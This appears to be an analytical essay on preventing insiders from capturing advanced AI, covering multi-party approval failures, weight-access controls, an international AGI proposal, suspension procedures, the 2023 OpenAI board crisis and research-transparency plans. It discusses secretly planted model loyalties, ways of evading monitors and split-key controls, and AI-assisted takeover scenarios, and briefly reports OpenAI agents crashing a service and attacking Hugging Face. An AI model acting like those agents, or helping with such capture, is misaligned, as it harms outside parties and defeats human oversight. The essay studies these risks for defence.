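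### Checking without looking, and looking without understanding

Even approvers who are neither corrupt nor frightened can get bored. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through four layers of fencing at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors, but according to Bunn and Sagan, nobody responded until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a storage building and pouring blood on its wall. A new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, even though it was before dawn.

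Approving safe requests all day makes people pay less attention, much as false alarms do. If 399 of 400 changes a day are harmless, an approver who agrees to everything without reading is right 99.75% of the time and saves time. Planted bad requests, like those used to test the log's readers, would show which approvers have stopped reading.

Citibank's mistake with the cosmetics company Revlon was different, because the people checking the payment did look at it. In August 2020 the bank meant to pass on $7.8 million of interest to Revlon's lenders, but it paid off the whole $894 million loan with its own money, three years early. One person had entered the payment, a second had checked it, and a third, a manager, had given final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields in the software. They filled in only one, and all three believed that was enough.

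All three people shared a false belief about the software, so the second and third checks added nothing for this error. If each had independently missed one error in 20, all three would have missed only one in 8,000. Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Fortunately for Citibank, a court could order this kind of loss returned, and an appeals court ruled in September 2022 that the bank could recover the money, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

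An AI project will have many settings as obscure as Citibank's, so the approver's screen should state the consequence of an order as well as its contents. A notice that $894 million was about to leave the bank would surely have made somebody stop. For a change to the training data, one approver could first test it on a small model and report how the model's behaviour changed, without having read the other person's description of the change. This test would catch large changes in behaviour but might well miss a narrow secret loyalty.

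### Nine keys with fewer than nine holders

An attacker can sometimes get enough keys to satisfy a voting rule by taking over a much smaller number of people or computers. Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, protected its customers' cryptocurrency with nine keys, and any withdrawal needed five of them. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four, so on paper no single organisation could take the money.

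In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO, which held another of the keys, gave the company permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, hackers then got into Sky Mavis's systems by compromising one employee. On 23 March 2022 they used the company's four keys and the leftover permission to take 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The theft was worth over $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*. The company had no proper system for spotting large withdrawals, and discovered the theft six days later, when a customer couldn't withdraw his money.

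Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five of the nine computers because some kept falling behind. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. That makes theft much harder, but if each computer is down 5% of the time, fewer than eight are available about 7% of the time. The higher threshold wouldn't have helped if one company had run eight of the computers. Sky Mavis has since added more key holders, which helps only if they are independent.

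Multichain, another cryptocurrency service, had even less real separation. Its customer Fantom Foundation told a Singapore court that Multichain's user agreement promised a key system "incapable of one-person control". Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that in July 2023 the team admitted all the key servers had been running under the chief executive's personal cloud account. This left customers exposed if he was dishonest or was arrested. Chinese police had detained him in May, and his colleagues couldn't get into the account. More than $130 million then left the service on 6 and 7 July, in what the team called an abnormal transfer by an unknown party. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, the team said his sister had moved about $107 million more to try to keep it safe.

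The hypothetical committee could easily have the same problem. If one company's IT department manages the phones of all five executives, anyone who controls that department could use their five keys and would need only one official's key to reach the required six. The nine members should trace each key to the person, device, cloud account and administrator it depends on, and do so again whenever someone gets a temporary permission. These permissions should expire automatically.

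A political faction can also gain control of all the keys. In August 1991 three Soviet officials had briefcases for authorising a nuclear strike: President Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Yazov helped lead the coup that began on 18 August. The plotters cut off Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday house in Crimea, and the officers who looked after his briefcase took it back to Moscow. Moiseyev worked under Yazov. Until the coup collapsed on 21 August, the plotters therefore held each briefcase or had authority over the man who held it.

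By later accounts, the commanders of the air force, navy and rocket forces had agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. If so, the real safeguard was that three more people could refuse. Two of the three briefcases had always been in the same ministry, so the three were never fully independent checks. The committee's four officials aren't fully independent either if they all owe their jobs to one head of state.

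### Everyone sees the same false screen

In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes as the largest theft of its kind ever reported. Bybit required at least three people to sign any transfer from the wallet involved, and the signers all approved this one even though none of them was corrupt.

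The signers used a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}, to see what they were approving. North Korean hackers had compromised the computer of one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers and altered the page. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the page still worked normally for other customers and changed only what Bybit's staff saw. On 21 February, the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to the right destination. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers were handing control of the whole wallet to the attackers, who emptied it of 401,347 ether.

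Shared equipment can make a group much more likely to approve a theft. If each of nine members has an independent 5% chance of approving one, the chance that six or more do so is about one in 870,000. But if they all read requests on the same system, and there is a 0.1% chance that somebody has tampered with it, the risk is at least one in 1,000. Adding a tenth member or raising the threshold to eight would barely reduce this risk, so the group would have to secure the system itself.

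Rivas and colleagues partly blame the signers for approving a message they hadn't read carefully, but they also say that people are very likely to do this and that designers should expect it. They recommend separate signing devices that display the request in readable form, so that a compromised laptop can't hide it. They also suggest automatically checking each request against fixed rules, and using a simpler wallet that could make only ordinary transfers, which were all Bybit needed.

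The committee could adopt all three. Each member's device would compute a hash of the actual order and compare it with the hash the machines are about to act on. Two or three members should use devices and software from different suppliers. The system that approves copies of the weights could allow copying only to a short list of registered machines, so a request to send them elsewhere would fail regardless of what the screen showed or how many members signed.

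### What AI companies require now

AI companies have published little about who must approve access to their model weights. When Anthropic announced its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. OpenAI had written in 2024 that staff need approval from several parties to reach storage containing model weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, instead sets overall security levels taken from the research organisation RAND.

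These measures are mainly meant to prevent theft. Anthropic's May 2025 policy placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request more access. An executive plotting capture would almost certainly fit that definition. The two-party requirement might still stop her, but Anthropic didn't promise that it would.

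It also matters whom the second approver answers to. Suppose two engineers both report to the executive, and each would approve a copy at her request half the time. Together they would let it through at least 25% of the time, and probably more, because the second would see that the first had agreed. An approver who answers to another member of the group would be much more useful. Companies could publish whether their approvers are independent in this sense, and whether a chief executive can overrule them, without helping thieves.

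Limiting how fast data can leave the data centre gives the second person more time. Cutting the hypothetical data centre's outgoing connection from 10 gigabits a second to 10 megabits a second would make copying the weights take 18.5 days. The slower connection could still carry ordinary text answers, since 10 megabits a second is roughly 300,000 tokens a second. But someone could still carry the weights out on a disk. The executive could also ask for a faster connection to back up the training data, so raising the limit should require as many approvals as copying the weights.

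### Nine governments and one model

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes these protections for a coalition of democracies that would develop AGI together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The coalition's members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

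The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill takes the general structure from Intelsat, the international organisation created in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

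Votes would be allocated by investment, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to decide most questions alone. MacAskill chose this split for feasibility, since the most likely alternative is a project that the United States dominates entirely. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include the basic contents of the model spec, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. He wants the spec to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

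The condition about founders could be all that stops the United States from making major decisions alone. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, countries that follow the project's rules would share 10%, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy equity but wouldn't get votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only shares that carry a vote, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. It would then need five other founders to agree to a major decision only because of the condition about founders. That condition is missing from the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix. The omission may well be an oversight, but it would remove the main limit on the largest member.

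Two physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches in all of them. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decryption would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill intends both safeguards to guard against defection by the United States, such as seizing the data centres once AGI existed. He thinks a coalition would insist on such checks because each country fears the others and because few leaders of democracies want to become dictators.

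He calls the note work in progress and expects the specifics to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating so much power in one project. More participants could also make the weights harder to protect from spies. He suggests splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

The main difficulty is that a computer can't run encrypted weights at any useful speed. To use the model, six founders have to let a data centre decrypt it, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy it. The split key protects the weights while they are in storage, but a project that uses its model all day has to keep them decrypted. The companies that MacAskill wants to hire to develop the AI would also need to work with the decrypted weights.

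The founders could try to avoid assembling the model anywhere. Each country could run one ninth of its layers and pass the results on. If each of the nine hops took 50 milliseconds, every token would take 0.45 seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take seven and a half minutes. Any one country could also stop the model by dropping out. To let any six countries run it without the others, each piece of the model would have to be stored in four countries. Preventing any five from having the whole model would require dividing it into at least 126 pieces, and any five would still have 125 of them, or 99.2% of the model. They could probably replace the missing piece with some further training.

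A more practical answer is to use chips that sign a statement of what they have loaded and keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. The founders could then release the key only to chips running the approved program. But in 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the protection of several such systems using cheap equipment. A government that had seized a data centre would have the same access and far better equipment.

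A kill switch doesn't solve this problem, because it stops only the machines it is connected to. If the United States had already copied the weights to a military data centre, a founder who shut down the shared machines would leave the United States with the only working copy. The switch is useful only before a copy leaves, and copying may take only minutes. The host country's soldiers can also enter the buildings that the switch's wires run through.

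## Acting on a breach

Locks and second approvers block only the actions the group thought to list. Anything else triggers an alarm, and the other members have to act on it themselves. Suppose an AI reader flags the invented executive's Friday instruction and a person agrees that it looks wrong. If the executive's eight colleagues have never settled what happens next, they will spend the first day arguing with her about procedure.

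### From alarm to remedy

The nine could adopt a procedure like this one while nobody is under suspicion.

| Step | Who acts | What evidence is enough | How the accused member answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the record | The people who run the logs, at any member's request | An alarm that a person has checked and not dismissed | She doesn't need to, since copying a record takes nothing from her |
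| Confirm what happened | One executive and one official, picked at random | The order itself, and proof that it came from her account | She says whether she gave the order, and why |
| Suspend her access | Any three members | An order that breaks a written rule, with no approval on record | She can demand a hearing within a day |
| Decide together | The other eight, by six votes | Evidence that she gave the order and knew it broke the rules | She sees all the evidence, calls witnesses and speaks last |
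| Restore or remove her | Staff, on the written decision of the eight | The result of the vote | She can ask an outside arbitrator to review it |

The committee has to preserve the record before any repair. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents overloaded and crashed an internal service where they had set up their message board. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring. A committee member should first copy the log, the training data and every model the executive could have altered, then enter the hashes of the copies in both logs.

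A log entry under the executive's name doesn't prove that she wrote it. One of her staff might have made a mistake, or a rival might have used her account to frame her. The two investigators can check which device signed the order and whether she had logged a hash for a planned test. They can also ask her, but that would warn her. If a plot could succeed quickly, the others should suspend her before anyone questions her.

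A suspension has to cover the member's staff and AI agents, or she can carry on through them. She keeps her seat and her vote on other business. To remove her for good, the others have to audit or retire the models she touched and encrypt the weights again under a new key. She still has her share of the old key, and five plotters who got hold of it would have the six shares they need. If the others clear her instead, they should restore her access at once and tell everyone who heard the accusation that it was wrong.

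### Automatic suspension or a vote

Let q be the chance that the accused member is guilty, M the harm of leaving a guilty member free to act, and F the harm of suspending an innocent one. Suspending her does less harm on average when

q × M > (1 − q) × F

which means when q is greater than F/(F + M). If a capture would be 1,000 times as bad as a few wasted days, suspension makes sense whenever the chance of guilt is above about 0.1%.

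Followed literally, this rule would shut the project down, because even the monitor's thousand or so raw alarms a day, nearly all false, would meet its threshold. The rule also works only if accusers are honest. If a 0.1% suspicion is enough, a faction that wants the executive out of the way before a vote can easily produce one as part of its own plot.

Machines could suspend a member after any of a few listed events, such as an attempt to switch off logging or load the weights without approval. Suspension would take seconds, and the member couldn't lobby anyone to prevent it. But she could read the list and avoid everything on it, and a rival who stole her credentials could use them to get her suspended. For most alarms, it is better for the machines to hold the suspicious order without suspending the member's access.

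A vote lets members consider the context, but it also gives the accused member's accomplices a say. Suppose each honest member, after seeing the evidence, votes against a guilty colleague with probability 0.9 and against an innocent one with probability 0.2. The table shows how often a vote among the other eight would go against the accused.

| Votes needed | Guilty, no accomplices | Guilty, two accomplices | Innocent |
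|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 20% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 89% | 1% |
| 6 | 96% | 53% | 0.1% |

Three votes seem about right for a short suspension, because two accomplices can hardly prevent it and an innocent member soon gets her access back. Six votes are better for removal, although three accomplices could then block it.

These figures assume that members judge independently, which they don't do in a purge. If the five executives want to remove an official, they need only one of the other three officials to reach six votes. The accusation against the official may be true, as it may have been for some of the generals purged under Xi.

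Some rules make a purge less rewarding. A suspended member should still count towards the total when the others vote. Otherwise, if decisions needed a simple majority, a faction of four could suspend two opponents and outvote the remaining three. Suspensions should lapse after four days unless six members vote to extend them, and nobody should be able to renew one on the same evidence. Whoever appointed a removed member should choose her successor, so that the remaining members can't give the seat to an ally. The log should also record who made the accusation and on what grounds, and a member who invents evidence should face removal too.

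### Six days against four

However fair the procedure is, it protects the group only if

detection time + deliberation time + action time < takeover time

The takeover time runs from the plotter's first visible step to the moment when the others can no longer undo her control.

Suppose the committee needs two days to notice and check the executive's first step, three days to hear her and vote, and one day to cut off her access and secure the data centres, for a total of six days. If she relies on human helpers and needs ten days to gain control, her eight colleagues have four days to spare. If AI agents do the same work in four days, she gains control while her colleagues are still deliberating, two days before they would have finished acting.

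Better detection alone wouldn't let them stop her in time. Even if they noticed her first step instantly, they would still need four days to deliberate and act, so at best they would finish when she does. If they instead suspended her first and deliberated afterwards, detection and action would take three days, one fewer than she needs. This is the strongest argument for allowing three members to suspend a colleague before the full hearing.

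Planning around averages is risky, though. If detection takes one day half the time and three days the other half, it still averages two days. Adding a day for action brings the total to either two days or four, so half of the plots that take four days succeed.

In its work on AI-enabled coups, Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Some parts of a plot would speed up less, because copying files depends on the connection and training depends on the number of chips. The members can also use AI to collect evidence and check alarms, but eight people still need time to read the evidence, listen to the accused and sleep. Only automatic blocks and prior approval are fast enough to stop a plot that takes an hour.

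OpenAI was far slower than this in the summer of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend, and Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

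### Powers to hold in advance

The one day allowed for action is realistic only if the members already hold the powers they need. Forethought warns that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some are safer because no one person can remove them.

The power to revoke credentials is the most useful. It fails if the administrator of the login system works for the executive, so the machines should accept a revocation signed by any three members without anyone else's help. The revocation must also close open connections and stop running agents, because an agent the executive has already started may otherwise keep working for days after she loses her password.

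If she ignores the revocation or has altered the login software, the others may have to cut the power. Staff at each data centre need written instructions about whose orders to obey and a switch that works without the project's own software, which they should practise using. Like the kill switches in MacAskill's proposal, cutting the power does not affect copies of the AI elsewhere, and it stops everyone's work, so it should be a last resort.

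Any member should be able to alert outsiders without the others' agreement, because a majority might be part of the plot. She needs legal permission to disclose secrets, a contact who will understand the message, and evidence that the contact can check, such as the signed summaries of the log. She also needs a means of communication that her colleagues don't control, because plotters may cut her off, as the men who plotted against Khrushchev and Gorbachev could do by controlling the two leaders' telephones.

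All of these powers work only if other people accept that the members giving the order are entitled to give it. OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023 how much this matters.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The directors complained that they could not oversee Altman because they could not rely on what he told them. Nobody accused him of trying to capture AI for himself.

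Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). In a 2024 podcast, she had complained that Altman never told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. McCauley testified to "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust Altman (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She described resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns among senior staff.

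Sutskever said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He made his case in a 52-page memo, which he sent only to the three independent directors. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as explaining that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and testified that it hadn't occurred to him to do so. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

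On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They publicly accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman recalled telling them that it was "a terrible way to execute" such a decision, and they answered that it was too late to stop it. Brockman resigned as president the same day. McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

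The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She soon joined the effort to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Many were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody had explained the decision, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares.

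Sutskever signed the letter himself. He told the court that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI could not survive without Altman, and Toner replying that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. He said the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, and that the others were far more supportive than he was. Toner disputes this and denies arranging the call with Anthropic.

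On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman, and he was back within five days of his removal. Toner and McCauley resigned, Sutskever lost his board seat, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

People still disagree about Microsoft's role. One of Musk's lawyers said Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had played a key part in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding the return and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He acknowledged preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Even if Microsoft never made a demand, its job offer gave employees a credible way to leave, which put the directors under heavy pressure.

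### The review and the trial

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances were not the reason for the removal. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

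WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they hadn't expected their decision to destabilise the company. The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

The summary is useful but hard to check. The investigators worked for a board that took over when Altman returned, and according to Tech Brew, they never produced a written report.

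The trial added conflicting testimony. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of misunderstandings, and said he had not been trying to deceive the board. The jury sided with him and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But Musk's suit was about whether they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission, so the verdict doesn't decide whether the directors were right to remove Altman.

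The directors' formal authority to remove Altman was not enough once employees and investors refused to follow them. This is only one case, and a better-prepared board might have succeeded. Beria's colleagues secured the army's support before they moved against him, whereas OpenAI's directors had not secured the support of the staff or Microsoft. But the directors faced the same dilemma, because a fuller inquiry might have convinced the staff but would also have given Altman more time to organise his defence.

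If the directors were mistaken, the employees' refusal was itself a safeguard. It worked because OpenAI needed its employees. If AI agents had been doing most of the work, the outcome would have depended more on whether they took orders from Altman or from the board.

### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee in late 2026

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee with some power to overrule the company. Its current powers come mainly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company.

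Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on these matters. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, had the power to delay releases.

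The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The nonprofit has to notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

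Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested model delays and had caused other delays by asking for more information. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had met no resistance. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is weaker evidence of the committee's influence, because Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes it to concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

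The committee had four members in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, has agreed to join. He will observe the company's board without a vote. This seems to fulfil OpenAI's promise that a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

These powers would help less against an insider plotting capture, who could keep the best model for herself without releasing it. The memorandum doesn't explicitly give the committee power to suspend an executive, revoke credentials or shut down a model in internal use. The right of approval might cover some of these actions, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract. The nonprofit's full board can remove the company's directors, but nearly all its members, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

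The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The memorandum partly remedies this by requiring the company to lend the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and AI models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could get investigators this way, but they would be employees of the company they were investigating.

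## Protecting the public from the group as a whole

The shared log, the six-vote threshold and the split key protect the invented committee's members from one another, but they do nothing to stop all nine from agreeing to keep control for themselves. Some of these safeguards would even make such an agreement easier to maintain.

### How transparency can entrench a group

Small ruling groups often lose power by splitting, and mutual transparency makes splits less likely.

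Suppose the nine are tempted to rule the country together. Without a log, each has to fear that another will use the AI to cheat the rest, so a joint takeover could end with eight of them in prison. If their odds are equal, each has a one-in-nine chance of getting all the power and an eight-in-nine chance of ruin. If a log lets them watch one another reliably, each can expect to keep about a ninth of the power. The average share is the same, but a cautious person who would refuse to join a takeover without the log might agree to one with it.

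This objection has some historical support. Dictatorships with legislatures and similar institutions lasted longer than those without them, though perhaps not because of these institutions. In Chile, the vetoes that protected the four commanders from one another did not protect their victims.

The log could also expose a member who wants to warn the public. If she asks the AI which documents Congress would need, or copies a month of old log entries, her eight colleagues can see it. They would see her as the one breaking the agreement, and could suspend her with the same three votes it takes to suspend a plotter.

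Whether mutual transparency is worth this cost depends on how much worse rule by one person would be than rule by nine. Suppose it cuts the chance that one member captures the AI from 20% to 5%, but raises the chance that the whole group keeps power from 10% to 30%. If rule by one person does 1 unit of harm and rule by nine does h, the expected harm is

0.20 + 0.10h without transparency

0.05 + 0.30h with it

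With these invented figures, transparency reduces the harm only if h is below 0.75. Nine people who have to agree will probably do fewer extreme things than one person, and at least one of them may be decent, so h is probably below 1. It is much harder to say whether it is below 0.75.

### How the committee's story ends

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces this problem in March 2028. Its members wonder whether they could rewrite the model spec to balance everyone's interests equally, whether "everyone" includes people outside America, and whether they need safeguards against their own hunger for power. They mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing matters.

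By 2030 the committee has the hard power but largely leaves democratic politics alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this can't last. People would eventually realise how much power comes with control of the AIs and demand that democratic institutions take over that control. The committee would then have to surrender its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy. If it chose subversion, it could probably stay in power indefinitely.

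In the more hopeful version, some members want to spread power widely. When their colleagues plot against democracy, they tell the press or Congress, and Congress demands control of the AIs. A united committee could ignore that demand, because its AIs would be running much of the government, industry and the armed forces. But a divided committee can't turn all the AIs against Congress, so Congress regains influence. Members who would have gone along with the plot in private may also be unwilling to defend it in public. Congress then takes control of the AIs, and perhaps the public eventually regains it.

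In the worse scenario, the plotters purge the members who object, overrule them or placate them with small concessions. Some plotters act out of ambition, while others fear that if power spread more widely, somebody else's superhuman AI might uncover something illegal or unethical they did on their way up. The AI could also make a takeover convenient by finding a nonviolent plan that is very unlikely to fail, perhaps one that keeps elections but manipulates public opinion.

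Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the decisive struggle to come in 2028, because that year's AI could already foresee all this. By 2030 every member would probably know whether the group's hold on power was secure, even if nobody outside could tell. Safeguards for the public therefore have to exist before the group has AI with that much foresight.

### Would anybody tell?

Mutual transparency can protect the public from the group as a whole only if at least one member is willing to tell outsiders what the group is doing. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being willing to talk, the chance that at least one will is 27% in a group of three, 61% in a group of nine and 88% in a group of twenty. A gradual purge can remove this protection. If the plotters replace all nine members with people who each have a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one will talk falls from 61%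 to 9%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. They are right about the numbers, but those people could still be outvoted. Suppose 30% of the people who might join would put the public first. They would have a 10% chance of forming a majority in a group of nine, and practically no chance in a Congress of 535 members. But Congress would almost certainly contain more than a hundred of them, who could ask questions in public and could not all be quietly expelled. Elections also give even selfish legislators a reason to care about people outside the group.

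### Who else could read the record

The public depends less on a member being brave enough to speak out if someone outside the group can already read its record. The possible readers differ in their weaknesses and in their reasons to act on what they find.

| Reader | Why they might act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They understand the work and can refuse to do it | The members can dismiss them or replace them with AI agents |
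| Outside auditors | Their reputation depends on finding problems | The group may control what they see and whether it hires them again |
| Legislators | They can summon witnesses, pass laws and cut off money | Many lack the expertise, and some are members' allies |
| Rival companies | They know what to look for and gain from exposing a competitor | They could copy the methods, and they too may want weak rules |
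| Foreign governments | They fear being at the mercy of whoever controls the AI | They could use what they learn for theft or blackmail |
| The public | Somebody without ties to the group may notice what others missed | Criminals and hostile states can read the record too |

The group could give outsiders some protection without showing them the log's contents. The invented committee's machines could send signed summaries of the log to a court and several legislators every few minutes. The summaries reveal little beyond the number of entries, but if all nine members later agreed to rewrite the log, the new version would not match the summaries already outside their control. Someone would still need to obtain the entries, through a leak or a court order, to compare them with the summaries.

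### Publishing nearly everything

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, proposed a far more open arrangement in July 2026. Under its Plan A, a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI development. Nearly all frontier AI research would become public, which the project calls total research transparency.

Plan A separates the data centres that run approved models for customers from those that do research and train new models. Companies would still own the research data centres, but American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would make sure that the companies recorded what happened there. The records would go into three databases:

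- An opaque internal database would hold the model weights, the models' internal activity, and some of the training data and settings. No human could look at it directly.
- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including the code, the prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Only people inside the site's security boundary could read it directly.
- A public database would record all the information that enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do with the machines and what outsiders ask to see.

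Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and whatever left the building would become public. Anyone could also buy computing time inside and have the same access as the company's researchers. Buyers could run experiments on half-trained models or have an AI search the records and write a report.

Plan A caps outgoing data at about one megabyte a second to protect the weights, and auctions the bandwidth. At that rate, even a thief who used the whole connection unnoticed would need 23 days to copy the hypothetical committee's 2-terabyte model.

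The cap also limits how much outsiders can read for themselves. It allows about 86 gigabytes out a day. The committee's log grows by 20 billion tokens a day, or roughly 80 gigabytes of text, which would use nearly all of that. Most of a larger project's record would have to stay inside, and the public would have to rely on AI readers there.

The AI Futures Project claims that total research transparency basically eliminates the threat of secret loyalties. Monitors would track and publish every step of training, so anyone who planted a loyalty would leave a trail. The project thinks this would work against governments as well as companies, unless the American and Chinese governments colluded.

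That claim seems too strong. One of the planners has acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the opaque database, where only AIs could fully examine it. The executive's Friday instruction would plant its examples in this kind of data. Outsiders could see her order, but if she described the new data as routine, they would need a trusted AI to find out what it contained. She would still take a much bigger risk than she does now, because she couldn't predict who might investigate or how.

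Plan A also reveals less about how people use finished models than about how companies train them. Data centres would have to log work in dangerous fields, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. For most other purposes, customers could use models somewhat behind the frontier without leaving a record. A member who asked such a model how to outmanoeuvre her colleagues might therefore leave no record for the public to find. But she would have a smaller advantage than in a closed project, because her rivals and the public could use the same models.

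### Leaks, theatre and surveillance

Publishing research also helps secret AI projects, which could copy the methods. The AI Futures Project estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithms would leak under total research transparency. The estimate falls to 47% under filtered transparency, where researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site. Finished models and partly redacted reports may leave the site, and so may the researchers, who remember what they have seen. Under algorithmic security, where the people stay on site and can't send information out, the estimate is 14%.

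The planners say they aren't security experts. But if their figures are about right, moving from full publication to filtered reports would prevent only another 20% of algorithms from leaking, while most outside scientists could no longer check the research. The planners accept the extra leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. They would also slow the discovery of new algorithms so that there would be less to leak. And they expect companies to race less if competitors can see every new method immediately.

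They concede that openness could encourage safety theatre. A company might avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests for misbehaviour, if everyone would see the results. Federal Reserve officials similarly disagreed less once they knew that their words would become public. But a company couldn't hide its model's faults just by not looking for them, because outsiders could buy computing time and run the tests themselves.

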